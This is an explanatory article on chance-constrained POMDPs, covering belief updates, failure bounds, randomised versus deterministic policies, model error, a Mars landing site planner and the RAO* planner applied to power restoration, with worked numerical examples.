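# Chance-constrained partially observable Markov decision processes and model uncertainty

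## Background on hidden states, failure bounds and wrong models

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices without seeing the true state of its surroundings. Engineers use POMDPs to plan for robots, aircraft, self-driving vehicles and medical treatment, where sensors are noisy and actions do not always have the intended effect. A chance-constrained POMDP also requires that the probability of the agent failing at any point before the end be no more than Δ, a bound the user chooses. The planner looks for the plan with the highest expected reward among those that meet the bound. It calculates both the reward and the failure probability from one assumed model, so the true failure probability can exceed Δ if that model is wrong.

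To illustrate the definitions, suppose a rover has to reach a target across ground that is soft with probability 0.1 and firm otherwise. Driving directly earns a reward of 10 on firm ground, but on soft ground it earns 0 and counts as a failure. A detour always earns 6. Before choosing, the rover may inspect the ground once, which reduces its reward by 1. The reading is correct 90% of the time on either kind of ground.

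### Hidden states and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP), the fully observable version of the model, has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state, a reward for each step and a starting distribution over states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action completely determine the distribution of the next state (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). A POMDP has the same components, but the agent cannot see the state. Instead, after each action it receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the new state.

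*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving from state s to s′ under action a, and Z(o | a, s′) for the probability of then observing o. R(s, a) is the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After taking action a and observing o it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

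b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, which gives a predicted probability for each state. The factor in front multiplies each prediction by how likely the observation was in that state. The agent then rescales the results to add up to one.

Inspecting the ground does not change it, so the rover's predicted belief is the same as its starting belief. A "firm" reading gives firm soil a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and soft soil a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The new belief in soft soil is 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. A "soft" reading gives both kinds of soil a weight of 0.09, so the new belief in soft soil is 0.5. This belief is no higher, even though the instrument is right nine times in ten, because the starting probability of soft soil was only 0.1.

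A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief (or to every history of actions and observations). It may also assign a probability to each of several actions, in which case it is a randomised policy. The value of a policy π is the total reward it earns on average from the initial belief b₀:

V^π(b₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

For the rover, which makes only one or two choices, γ can be 1. Driving direct has value 0.9 × 10 = 9. After a "firm" reading, driving direct earns about 9.88 on average and the detour earns 6, so the rover should drive direct. After a "soft" reading, driving direct earns 5 on average, so the rover should take the detour. Inspecting and then acting on the reading has value −1 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.18 × 6 = 8.18. This policy fails only if the reading is "firm" when the soil is soft, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

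| Policy | Expected reward | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drive direct | 9 | 0.1 |
| Inspect, then act on the reading | 8.18 | 0.01 |
| Take the detour | 6 | 0 |

The other deterministic policies, such as inspecting and then ignoring the result, earn less than one of these three at no lower risk.

### The failure bound

Expected reward on its own is a poor guide to risk. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, compare a policy that pays 10,000 with probability 1/100, and otherwise nothing, with a policy that pays 100 with probability 99/100. The first has the higher expectation, 100 against 99, and leaves the agent with nothing almost every time. A chance constraint leaves the objective alone and restricts the policies that may compete for it:

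maximise V^π(b₀) subject to P^π(any failure | b₀) ≤ Δ

The designer decides what counts as failure. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a set of forbidden state-action pairs. The probability on the left is the policy's execution risk. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) systematically derives this risk for POMDPs in a form that a planner can compute belief by belief.

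At Δ = 0.1, all three policies in the table qualify and the rover drives direct, with a failure probability exactly at the bound. At Δ = 0.02, driving direct no longer qualifies and inspecting is best. At Δ = 0.005, only the detour qualifies. Suppose the probabilities in the example are the planner's nominal model, meaning its single best guess at how the world works. A policy's nominal performance is its expected reward when that guess is correct. Tightening the bound from 0.1 to 0.02 then lowers nominal performance by 0.82, from 9 to 8.18, or about 9%, and reduces the failure probability to a tenth of what it was.

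The bound applies to the whole run, as seen from the start, so an agent that replans along the way can go wrong if it reuses the same bound. Suppose Δ = 0.01, which the inspecting policy just meets. After a "firm" reading, driving direct carries a risk of 0.012. A rover that replanned then with the same bound, and without randomising, would reject the direct drive and take the detour. It would therefore take the detour after either reading and earn 5, less than if it had never inspected. After a "firm" reading, it should apply a bound of 0.01/0.82, because that reading occurs only 82% of the time and the other branch carries no risk.

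Replanning can also let the total risk exceed the bound. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies self-driving vehicles that plan N steps ahead, carry out the first step and plan again. If the full trip has T steps and a risk bound of Δ, a natural scheme allows each plan a proportionate share of the risk, ΔN/T. The paper proves that every plan may use its whole share on the first step, so the total risk can reach ΔN. With a 1% bound, a trip of 100 steps and plans of 10 steps, the vehicle could run a 10% risk even though every plan stayed within its share. To prevent this, the planner keeps a running risk budget and subtracts the risk of each action. The vehicle makes an emergency stop when the remaining budget will not cover a new plan.

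### Penalties and expected costs

An older way to discourage failure is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever failure occurs. With a penalty of L, driving direct is worth 9 − 0.1L to the rover, inspecting 8.18 − 0.01L, and the detour still 6. Driving direct is best while L is below about 9.1, inspecting is best from there up to 218, and the detour is best above that. A designer who wants at most a 2% risk can therefore use any penalty between 9.1 and 218. That range is wide in a problem this small, but the designer cannot know where it lies without solving the problem, and its edges move whenever the rewards or the sensor change.

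Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, cite earlier work in which the results were too sensitive to the penalty value chosen, and policies took far too much risk or far too little. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, observe that the people responsible for a space mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure, which a penalty sets only indirectly.

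A constrained POMDP tracks a cost separately from the reward and requires the expected total cost to stay under a limit. This suits fuel or wear, but it is less useful for preventing disasters, because plans with the same expected cost can have different chances of disaster. A plan that does 10 units of damage in one run out of ten, and none in the others, has the same expected cost as a plan that does 1 unit every run. If only heavy damage counts as failure, the first plan fails 10% of the time and the second never does.

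Still, the two formulations overlap. If the only cost is 1 at the moment of failure, and failure ends the run, then the expected cost equals the probability of failure. Khonji, Jasour and Williams proved more generally that any chance-constrained POMDP can be rewritten as a constrained POMDP, so an algorithm for constrained POMDPs also solves chance-constrained ones. The cost must be counted at most once per run. If 1% of runs contain five violations each and the rest contain none, the expected number of violations is 0.05, but the probability of failure is 0.01.

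Expected-cost limits and chance constraints share another defect: a policy can exceed the limit after a bad observation, as long as the average over all possible observations stays within it. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must pass through one of two tunnels with an expected cost of at most 5. Rocky ground costs 10 in wheel damage. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and tunnel B is known to be clear. If a bad reading raises the rover's belief in rocks in tunnel A to 0.8, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. The optimal policy still sends the rover in, because a good reading would have brought the expected cost well under 5 and the average over both readings is within the limit.

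Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". A bound on failure probability that applies only at the starting belief has the same problem, because the agent can act recklessly on some branches if the risk on others is low enough to keep the average within the bound. Their formulation adds a constraint at every history the agent can reach, which keeps the cost already incurred plus the expected future cost within the limit.

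### Why a coin flip can do better

At Δ = 0.005 the rover had to take the detour for 6 points, although inspecting exceeds the bound by only half a percentage point. Suppose instead that it flips a fair coin, inspects on heads and takes the detour on tails. Its failure probability is then half of 0.01, or 0.005, and its expected reward is halfway between 8.18 and 6, or 7.09. The rover has to flip before inspecting. If it always inspected and flipped only after a "firm" reading, the risk would again be 0.005 but the reward would be 6.59, because it would lose reward on every inspection and ignore half of the "firm" readings.

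Randomizing helps because deterministic policies offer only certain failure probabilities. The rover has three such policies worth considering, with failure probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and a bound between two of these leaves part of the permitted risk unused. Choosing between two policies at random, with the right probabilities, uses the remainder. At Δ = 0.02, driving direct with probability 1/9 and inspecting otherwise yields 8.27, a little better than inspecting every time. At Δ = 0.1, randomizing adds nothing because driving direct already uses all the permitted risk.

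Chatterjee and colleagues note that deterministic policies may do arbitrarily worse than randomised ones. If the rover's detour earned 0, for example, the best deterministic policy at Δ = 0.005 would also earn 0, while the same coin flip would earn 3.55.

Many designers still refuse to decide by coin flip. Khonji, Jasour and Williams argue that users rarely trust chance to make decisions in safety-critical systems, and Grand-Clément raises the same difficulty for medicine, where a doctor would have to explain why a random number generator picked the treatment. Whether a coin flip is acceptable also depends on what the bound is for. If the coin lands heads, the rover runs a 1% risk, twice the stated limit. An agency that flies hundreds of rovers and cares about the overall loss rate can accept that, but the crew of a single mission may see it as a breach.

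Requiring a deterministic policy lowers the rover's score by 1.09 points here and makes the computation harder. Choosing a deterministic policy under a risk limit resembles packing indivisible items into a knapsack, and Khonji and colleagues used that resemblance to prove the problem NP-hard (no efficient exact algorithm exists unless P = NP), even when the plan has only two steps and the agent sees the state perfectly. Without the risk limit, a POMDP of fixed length can be solved exactly and efficiently. They also gave an algorithm for fixed-length plans that comes within any chosen fraction of the best deterministic policy in reasonable time.

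### When the model itself is wrong

The rover is uncertain about three things. The first is chance in outcomes, such as whether the instrument misreads this time. The second is the hidden state, which is the actual soil on this stretch of ground. The third is the model, meaning whether the true probability of soft soil is 0.1 and whether the instrument is right 90% of the time.

The standard chance constraint accounts for randomness in outcomes and uncertainty about the hidden state, but not for errors in the model. The failure probability of 0.01 is the frequency of soft soil multiplied by the instrument's error rate, and the constraint makes no allowance for either being wrong. If soft soil were three times as common as the model assumes, inspecting would fail 3% of the time, yet a planner with a bound of 0.02 would have approved it. Updating the belief does not automatically correct such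 errors, because the agent uses the same T and Z to update its belief and to forecast risk. A wrong sensor model therefore distorts the agent's estimate of its current state as well as its forecast of what will happen next. An agent can learn about an unknown parameter if the designer treats that parameter as another hidden state and gives it a prior, but the guarantee is then an average over that prior.

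Work on chance constraints is generally explicit about assuming a known model. Ono and colleagues take the distribution of disturbances as known. Huang and colleagues take the distributions of motion and sensor noise as known, and assume that somebody has learned and validated the models beforehand, independently of the planner. This division of labour is reasonable, but the safety guarantee is then only as good as the validation.

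Kraske and colleagues give reasons to worry that a model may be wrong: cameras drift out of calibration, temperature sensors get damaged, and designers often tune parameters by hand. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) assumes that the robot's true dynamics are unknown and the planner has only a nominal model. It still requires a stated probability of success, but that probability is an average over randomly drawn planning problems and need not hold for any particular one.

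To reason about a wrong model, a planner needs to say which other models are possible. These form the uncertainty set. In the fully observable case, *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it as a set of transition functions and scores each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable member. The worst-case policy, also called the robust policy, is the one with the best such score:

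maximise over π the minimum over models M in the set of V^π(b₀; M)

A robust POMDP applies the same rule when the state is hidden, and its uncertainty set may include sensor models too. Kraske and colleagues address the reverse problem, for designers who cannot say how wrong their model might be. They fix a policy and a minimum acceptable value, then search for the largest error in the observation probabilities at which the policy still reaches that value. The worst-case value never rises as the permitted error grows, so they can find this largest error by repeatedly halving a search interval.

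Worst-case reward and a failure bound are separate safeguards. The robust rule treats a rover stuck in soft soil as 10 points not earned, so it can select a plan with a high probability of getting stuck if the plan earns enough reward elsewhere. The chance constraint limits that probability, but only under the nominal model.

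## Choosing a Mars landing site under a failure bound

Chance constraints began in industrial planning. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced them for decisions spread over time under uncertainty, and water engineers adopted a multi-stage version in the 1970s. Space agencies state some of their requirements in the same form. Before the Spirit and Opportunity rovers entered the Martian atmosphere in January 2004, ground operators had to decide whether to correct each spacecraft's course once more. According to Ono and colleagues, they checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, which correspond to failure bounds of Δ = 9% and Δ = 4%.

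Operators on Earth cannot make such decisions during the descent. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes, but a signal took 14 minutes to travel between the planets. Ono and colleagues therefore developed a planner that computes a policy in advance, which the spacecraft can store as a look-up table. They assume that the lander observes its state exactly and that the probability distribution of every disturbance is known. Planning with a hidden state needs other methods.

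### Putting a price on failure

The usual way to solve a fully observed problem is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. It finds the best action in every possible state at that step, stores the expected cost, and uses the stored costs to find the best actions one step earlier. This works because the total cost is a sum over steps, so the lowest-cost way for a vehicle to continue depends only on its current state, whatever cost it has already incurred.

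The probability of failing at some point during a run is not a sum of this kind. When a vehicle is inside an obstacle at step 4, the run counts as a new failure only if the vehicle was safe at steps 1 to 3, and its current position does not contain that information.

Ono and colleagues replace the joint constraint with a stricter one that does add up. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Let Iₖ equal 1 if the state at step k is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The new constraint is

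E[ Σₖ Iₖ ] ≤ Δ

The left side is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of having at least one. Any policy that meets this constraint therefore meets the original one too.

The planner then moves the constraint into the objective by charging a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, for every unsafe step. With gₖ as the ordinary cost of step k, the backward calculation becomes

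Jₖ(x) = minimum over actions u of E[ gₖ(x, u) + λ Iₖ(x) + Jₖ₊₁(next state) ]

For a fixed λ, dynamic programming solves this exactly, and a second backward pass computes the risk of the resulting policy. Raising λ never raises that risk, so the planner can keep two values of λ, a lower one whose policy violates the bound and a higher one whose policy satisfies it, and narrow the interval between them with a standard root-finding method. It stops when the remaining error is small and returns the policy for the higher value. The search typically takes 10 to 30 rounds.

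The planner makes two checks before searching. If the optimal policy at λ = 0 already keeps the risk within Δ, it doesn't need to search. If even the lowest-risk policy exceeds Δ, it reports that the problem has no solution.

λ is the same kind of penalty as L in the example of the rover on soft ground, except that the designer now states the acceptable risk and the algorithm finds the penalty.

### The duality gap

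Sometimes no penalty produces the risk the designer asked for. At Δ = 0.005, the rover on soft ground inspects when the penalty is below 218, which carries a risk of 0.01, and takes the detour when the penalty is above 218, which carries no risk. The search ends with the detour, which has a value of 6.

Suppose the rover also had a slower inspection routine that earned 6.5 with a risk of exactly 0.005. This would be the best deterministic policy within the bound, but it would not be optimal at any penalty. At a penalty of 218 it is worth 6.5 − 1.09 = 5.41, while the ordinary inspection and the detour are both worth 6. The ordinary inspection is better than the slower routine at lower penalties, and the detour is better at higher ones.

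The search over λ also gives an upper limit on the value any policy could achieve. For the rover, this limit is the penalised value at λ = 218 plus λ times the permitted risk, which is 6 + 218 × 0.005 = 7.09. The duality gap is the difference between this limit and the value of the best deterministic policy. Without the slower routine, the gap is 1.09.

The rover also earned 7.09 by flipping a coin between inspecting and taking the detour. In *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016) proved that the values match because choosing a policy at random at the start recovers exactly the duality gap. With a single constraint, two policies are always enough.

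How much randomising helps depends on the terrain. It reduced the cost in 37 of 200 path-planning problems with randomly placed obstacles, often only slightly. On another map, with a 2% bound on risk, the deterministic planner chose a path with an expected length of 130.8 and a risk of 0.64%. Choosing randomly between that path and one with a length of 98.7 and a risk of 2.28% cut the expected length by about a fifth, to 104.2.

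*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) gives conditions under which a continuous-time version of the problem has no duality gap. One condition is that the failure probability must change continuously as the penalty on failure rises, which it does not do in the Mars landing study.

### Two landing sites on real terrain

The landing study by Ono and colleagues uses a 2 km by 2 km area of Mars called East Margaritifer, mapped from orbit. A resolution of one metre gives four million possible landing points at each stage. The lander can move its projected landing point three times, by up to 3,000 m on entering the atmosphere, by up to 20 m during powered descent, and by up to 6 m when it detects hazards near the ground. After each correction, a Gaussian error shifts the point, with three standard deviations equal to 500 m, 10 m and 2 m respectively.

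Landing on a steep slope or among rocks counts as failure. The objective is to minimize the distance the rover must then drive to visit its science targets, which are chosen from nine on the map.

| Bound Δ | Price λ (metres) | Risk of the chosen policy | Reported expected drive | Aim point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m | near target D |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.016% | 644.82 m | near target E |
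| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | near target E |

The planner minimizes driving distance, so the penalty for failure is also measured in distance. At the 1% bound, losing the lander counts as 725 m of extra driving. This is the penalty at which the policy's risk comes to about 1%, not an estimate of the spacecraft's value, which a mission manager would put far higher.

In the middle row, the plan carries less than a sixth of the allowed risk. Target D requires less driving, but target E has fewer obstacles around it. As λ rises past about 800, the best aim point switches from D to E, and the risk drops abruptly from above 0.1% to below it. The planner therefore has to aim for E to stay within the bound.

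When Ono, El Chamie and colleagues returned to this case, they found an expected drive of 645.49 m for the deterministic policy, with a risk of 0.016%, and 641.02 m for a policy aimed at the other site, with a risk of 0.574%. Choosing the first policy with probability 84.9% and the second otherwise brings the risk to exactly 0.1% and the average drive to 644.82 m. The figure in the table therefore appears to be the limit from the search over λ, and the expected drive under the policy that the planner returned is about 0.67 m longer. Choosing randomly in this way would save that 0.67 m, but with a 15% chance of sending the lander to a site with almost six times the permitted risk.

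Tightening the bound from 1% to 0.01% adds 7.73 m, or 1.2%, to the expected drive. Nearly all of the increase comes from the move to target E. The increase is small because this map has a second site that is much safer and almost as convenient, so it is little guide to how much a tight bound would lengthen the drive on other terrain.

With randomly placed science targets, the planner took about three minutes on average on an ordinary computer of the time. It has to evaluate every state in every round of the search, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) avoids this by sampling possible futures. It solved a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ observed states in three minutes, and on smaller problems its reward was a few percent below the best achievable.

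### How cautious the approximation is

Boole's inequality counts a run once for each unsafe step, so the planner overestimates its risk. To measure the overestimate, Ono and colleagues planned paths across a grid with random obstacles and simulated each policy 10,000 times.

| Bound Δ | Risk calculated by the planner | Failures in simulation | Simulated failures as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
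| 10% | 8.70% | 8.05% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.81% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 60% |

Every policy stayed within its bound. The calculated risk is below the bound because of the duality gap and the search tolerance, and the simulated failure rate is below the calculated risk because of Boole's inequality. The simulated rate in the bottom row is imprecise, since 0.06% of 10,000 runs is only six failures.

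The overestimate grows with the permitted risk. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) removes it by adding one bit to the state that records whether the run has been safe so far. Each run then counts as at most one failure, and dynamic programming works without the approximation. In a vehicle-steering problem that required only 60% safety, the resulting policy had an objective value of 4,122 (lower is better), against 5,822 for the method based on Boole's inequality. In a fishery problem that required 75% safety, the Boole-based method had no feasible solution. The difference disappears as the achievable safety approaches 100%, so it matters little for a mission with a failure bound of 1% or less.

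Under the exact method, once the bit records a failure, further violations no longer count, so the policy ignores the safety limits for the rest of the run. In one simulation, vehicles that had strayed into the forbidden area kept driving through it, whereas the method of Ono and colleagues, which penalizes every unsafe step, steered them out as fast as possible. This problem does not arise if failure destroys the vehicle, but Schmid and colleagues concede that such policies may be controversial in many applications.

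### When the errors are larger than the model assumes

These simulations drew their disturbances from the same distribution used in planning, so they test the approximation but not what happens if that distribution is wrong.

A simplified landing gives an idea of the answer. Suppose a field of rocks lies to one side of the aim point, and the lander fails if its error in that direction exceeds the distance to the rocks. The planner assumes a Gaussian error with a standard deviation σ of 167 m, as in the first stage of the landing study, and ignores the small later corrections. It places the aim point z standard deviations from the rocks, where z is just large enough for the calculated risk to equal Δ. If the true standard deviation is k times as large, the true probability of failure is

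1 − Φ(z/k)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With k = 1.5 the results are:

| Bound Δ | Distance to the rocks | True failure probability | Multiple of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 214 m (1.28σ) | 19.6% | 2 |
| 1% | 388 m (2.33σ) | 6.0% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 515 m (3.09σ) | 2.0% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 620 m (3.72σ) | 0.66% | 66 |

A tighter bound still makes the lander safer, with a failure probability of 0.66% rather than 6%. But the same model error multiplies a tight bound by far more than a loose one, because the tails of a Gaussian fall off so steeply that widening the distribution raises the tail probability by a larger factor farther from the centre. A mission that planned for one loss in 10,000 would face about one in 150. For small bounds the multiple is roughly k · exp(z²(1 − 1/k²)/2), which grows rapidly with z.

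An error of this size is realistic. *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, by Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, describes how engineers estimated the ellipse in which Spirit would land with 99% probability. Under the atmosphere model used in development, atmospheric uncertainty alone gave an ellipse 38 km long. A dust storm in December 2003 led the team to update the model, and the length rose to 59 km. By the final approach, navigation errors contributed only 5 km, spacecraft properties 13 km and winds 3 km. The engineers found that taking the square root of the sum of the squared contributions closely matched their full simulations. This gives a total length of about 41 km with the old atmosphere model and 61 km with the new one, a ratio of 1.5.

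The team caught this change because a spacecraft orbiting Mars observed the atmosphere about a week before the landing. Even so, Harwood (2004) reported in *Spirit's landing more dramatic than first thought* that Spirit's parachute opened about a mile lower than expected and that the size of the storm's effect surprised the engineers. Spirit landed safely, but one descent is not enough to tell whether the updated spread was right.

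The engineers added margins to the ellipse they got from the probability calculation. Knocke and colleagues list allowances for an atmosphere 2.5% denser or thinner than modelled, wind estimates wrong by a factor of two, map errors and several other effects. Together these allowances added 5.5 km to each end of the ellipse and 2.5 km to each side.

A planner can make a similar allowance by setting a lower risk bound than it needs. To keep the true risk at 1% when the spread might be 1.5 times too small, the simplified lander needs a distance of 3.49σ, which corresponds to a bound of about 0.024% under the assumed model. If the same correction held at East Margaritifer, where hazards lie on all sides, it would add less than 8 m of driving. To keep the true risk at 0.01%, the planner would need a bound of about one in 80 million. No realistic amount of landing data could confirm that the errors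 are still Gaussian that far from the centre. Both corrections also depend on 1.5 being the largest plausible ratio, and the planner can express that judgement only if it accepts a set of models instead of one.

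## The RAO* planner for a science rover and a power grid

Santana and colleagues tested their planner, RAO*, on two problems. One involves autonomous agents that gather scientific data, such as a planetary rover. The other is power restoration. The Mars landing planner assumed that the lander's position was always known, but after a storm a power company often doesn't know which line has a fault. A fault on one line opens a circuit breaker, which cuts off the whole area that the breaker feeds, so the company knows only roughly where the fault is. Operators restore supply by opening and closing switches in sequence to isolate the faulty lines and reconnect as many customers as possible, which would be fairly easy if they knew exactly where the faults were.

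RAO* takes a chance-constrained POMDP with a fixed number of steps and finds the best deterministic policy within the risk bound. In *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, Santana contrasts this aim with minimum-risk planning, which he considers too conservative. On a damaged power network, for example, the plan with the least risk is to leave every switch open, which restores no one's electricity.

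### Risk when the state is hidden

Let er(b) be a policy's execution risk from belief b. To calculate it, the planner separates the runs that fail at the present step from those that survive it and fail later. If the policy chooses action a, the first group has probability

r(b) = Σₛ b(s) v(s, a)

where v(s, a) is 1 if taking action a in state s counts as a failure, and 0 otherwise. The remaining runs have probability 1 − r(b), but their hidden states no longer follow b, because the failures have removed some of them. They follow

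b⁺(s) = b(s) (1 − v(s, a)) / (1 − r(b))

From here the planner predicts the next state and applies Bayes' rule in the usual way, starting from b⁺. The result is a probability P⁺(o) for each observation o among the surviving runs, and a new belief bₒ. The execution risk is then

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) Σₒ P⁺(o) er(bₒ)

At the last step, the execution risk is r(b). *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) proves a matching recursion for agents that can see their state. In that case, the execution risk is a linear function of the variables that describe the plan, and an integer-programming solver can find the best deterministic plan.

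A small power network illustrates the recursion. Line A feeds line B, so after a storm the operator has to close the switch on A first. Out of every 1,000 such storms, 900 damage neither line, 10 damage only A, 50 damage only B and 40 damage both. Feeding power into a damaged line counts as a failure and ends the run. After the operator closes A, an indicator reports whether B is damaged and is right 80% of the time. Closing A restores 6,000 homes if the line is sound, and closing B restores another 4,000 under the same condition. Homes already restored still count if the run fails later.

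Suppose the policy is to close A, then close B only if the indicator shows no damage. Closing A fails in 50 of 1,000 storms, so r(b) is 0.05. In the other 950 storms, A was sound, and B is damaged in 50 of them. The belief that B is damaged falls from 0.09 to 0.053 before the indicator reports anything, because A's survival is evidence about B.

The indicator then gives a clear reading in 730 of the 950 storms, and B is damaged in 10 of those. It gives a warning in the other 220, and B is damaged in 40 of those. The policy closes B only after a clear reading, so

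er(b) = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.768 × 0.0137 + 0.232 × 0) = 0.06

A direct count agrees: 50 storms fail at the first switch and 10 at the second.

| Policy | Expected homes restored | Execution risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both switches open | 0 | 0 |
| Close A only | 5,700 | 0.05 |
| Close A, then B after a clear reading | 8,580 | 0.06 |
| Close A, then B after a warning | 6,420 | 0.09 |
| Close both whatever the reading | 9,300 | 0.10 |

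Santana and colleagues present their derivation as an improvement on how earlier work on constrained POMDPs handled chance constraints. Adding up expected violations, as the Mars planner does, would overestimate the risk here too. B is damaged and the indicator is clear in 18 of the 1,000 storms, so the total would be 50 + 18 = 68 and the estimated risk 0.068. In 8 of those 18 storms, A was also damaged and the run had already failed, so the sum counts those runs twice.

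Discounting causes the opposite error. Many constrained POMDPs discount later costs, and with a discount factor of 0.95, a failure that is certain to occur at step 50 would count as less than 0.08 of a failure. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) rules out discounting because risk matters throughout the plan.

A planner can also include the factor 1 − r(b) but fail to condition the belief on survival, which can make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose a storm has damaged exactly one of the two lines, with equal probability, and the operator closes both. The plan is certain to fail, but a planner that kept the original belief of 0.5 for line B would calculate the probability of failure as 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

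Conditioning on survival makes the calculation exact, but it also makes it depend on how often the two lines fail together, which a power company may not know well. If A and B had the same individual damage rates (5% and 9%) but failed independently, the true risk of closing B after a clear reading would be 0.067. If they never failed together, it would be 0.068. With a bound of 0.065, the exact recursion would approve this policy only because 40 storms damage both lines, and the policy could break the bound if that figure were wrong. The true risk cannot exceed the cruder sum of 0.068, however the two faults are related. The sum is therefore useful when the joint damage rate is unknown, though it is needlessly cautious when the rate is known.

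### Searching the tree of beliefs

RAO* searches a tree that alternates between actions and observations. Each belief is an OR node, because the planner needs only one good action there. An action is an AND node, because the planner can't control which observation follows and the policy must include a continuation for every possible one. With ten actions and ten observations, there are 100 beliefs after one step and a million after three.

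RAO* avoids building most of the tree by using two admissible heuristics, meaning their estimates are never too pessimistic. For each unexplored belief, the value heuristic never underestimates the best obtainable reward, and the risk heuristic never overestimates the lowest obtainable risk. According to *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the value heuristic guides the search towards promising branches, and the risk heuristic removes branches that would break the risk bound.

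For the power network, a suitable value heuristic would assume that the operator is about to learn exactly which lines are damaged. The simplest risk heuristic assumes that nothing will go wrong later, so it is zero everywhere. Suppose the risk bound is 0.065. Closing A has an estimated value of 9,300 homes and an estimated risk of 0.05, which is within the bound, while leaving A open has a value of zero. RAO* therefore explores what happens after closing A and calculates how much risk the operator can take after each reading.

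The bound permits 65 failures in 1,000 storms, and closing A uses 50 of them, leaving 15. Closing B after a warning would fail in 40, which is too many even if the operator took no risk after a clear reading, so RAO* prunes that branch. Closing B after a clear reading fails in 10, so RAO* keeps that branch. The planner then propagates these results back to the start, which gives a value of 8,580 and a risk of 0.06. The search ends because every part of this policy has been explored and the optimistic estimates rule out a better one.

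In general, if the parent belief has a bound of Δ, the bound for the belief after observation i is

Δᵢ = [ (Δ − r(b)) / (1 − r(b)) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ P⁺(oⱼ) h(bⱼ) ] / P⁺(oᵢ)

where h(bⱼ) is the risk heuristic for each of the other observations. The numerator takes the risk that remains after the current step and subtracts the least that the other branches could use. Dividing by the probability of the observation converts the result into a risk from that belief onwards. After a warning, it comes to 15/220, or 0.068, and closing B carries a risk of 0.182.

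A branch can pass this test and still exceed the bound when combined with others. With a bound of 0.095, closing A leaves an allowance of 45 failures in 1,000. Closing B after a clear reading uses 10 of these and closing it after a warning uses 40, so either is acceptable alone but both together are not. Zhitnikov and Indelman, in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022), point out that RAO* prunes with a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the bound. The planner still has to work out which combination of the surviving branches fits, and this search is the source of the knapsack-like difficulty of deterministic planning.

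The speed of RAO* therefore depends heavily on its heuristics. Ayton and Williams report that with effective heuristics, it quickly finds optimal policies for very large problems. Good heuristics are hard to write for an unfamiliar environment, and in the worst case RAO* recomputes the best policy every time it adds a belief, until it has gone through every possible policy. Ayton and Williams's planner, Vulcan, needs only a rough default policy, which is easier to supply than a numerical forecast of reward or risk, but they designed it for agents that can observe their state.

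RAO* has been applied beyond the two original problems. In *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Jasour and colleagues model traffic as a chance-constrained POMDP with one agent that the planner controls and several uncontrolled agents, each of which chooses from a set of manoeuvres. The standard formulation treats actions as a sequence without durations, which is an obstacle in such settings. Santana's thesis addresses this by combining RAO* with a separate algorithm for scheduling tasks of uncertain length.

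### Early stopping and limits on total payoff

An agent that has to act within a second may need to interrupt the search. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this is dangerous with RAO* because its risk heuristic is optimistic, so the estimated risk of the current best policy can be far too low until the search is complete. In their example, the risk bound is 2/3, and the interrupted search gives an estimate of 1/4 for a policy whose real risk is at least 3/4. The estimate is low because the search has not yet reached a state where most of the danger lies, and the simple heuristic treats that state as safe.

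Their own algorithm makes the opposite assumption, that the risk is 1, and lowers this figure only when simulations find enough successful outcomes to justify it. If time runs out, the current figure is a valid upper limit on the lowest achievable risk. If that limit is still too high, the algorithm can report that it cannot guarantee staying within the permitted risk, and it switches to the policy with the lowest upper limit on risk it has found.

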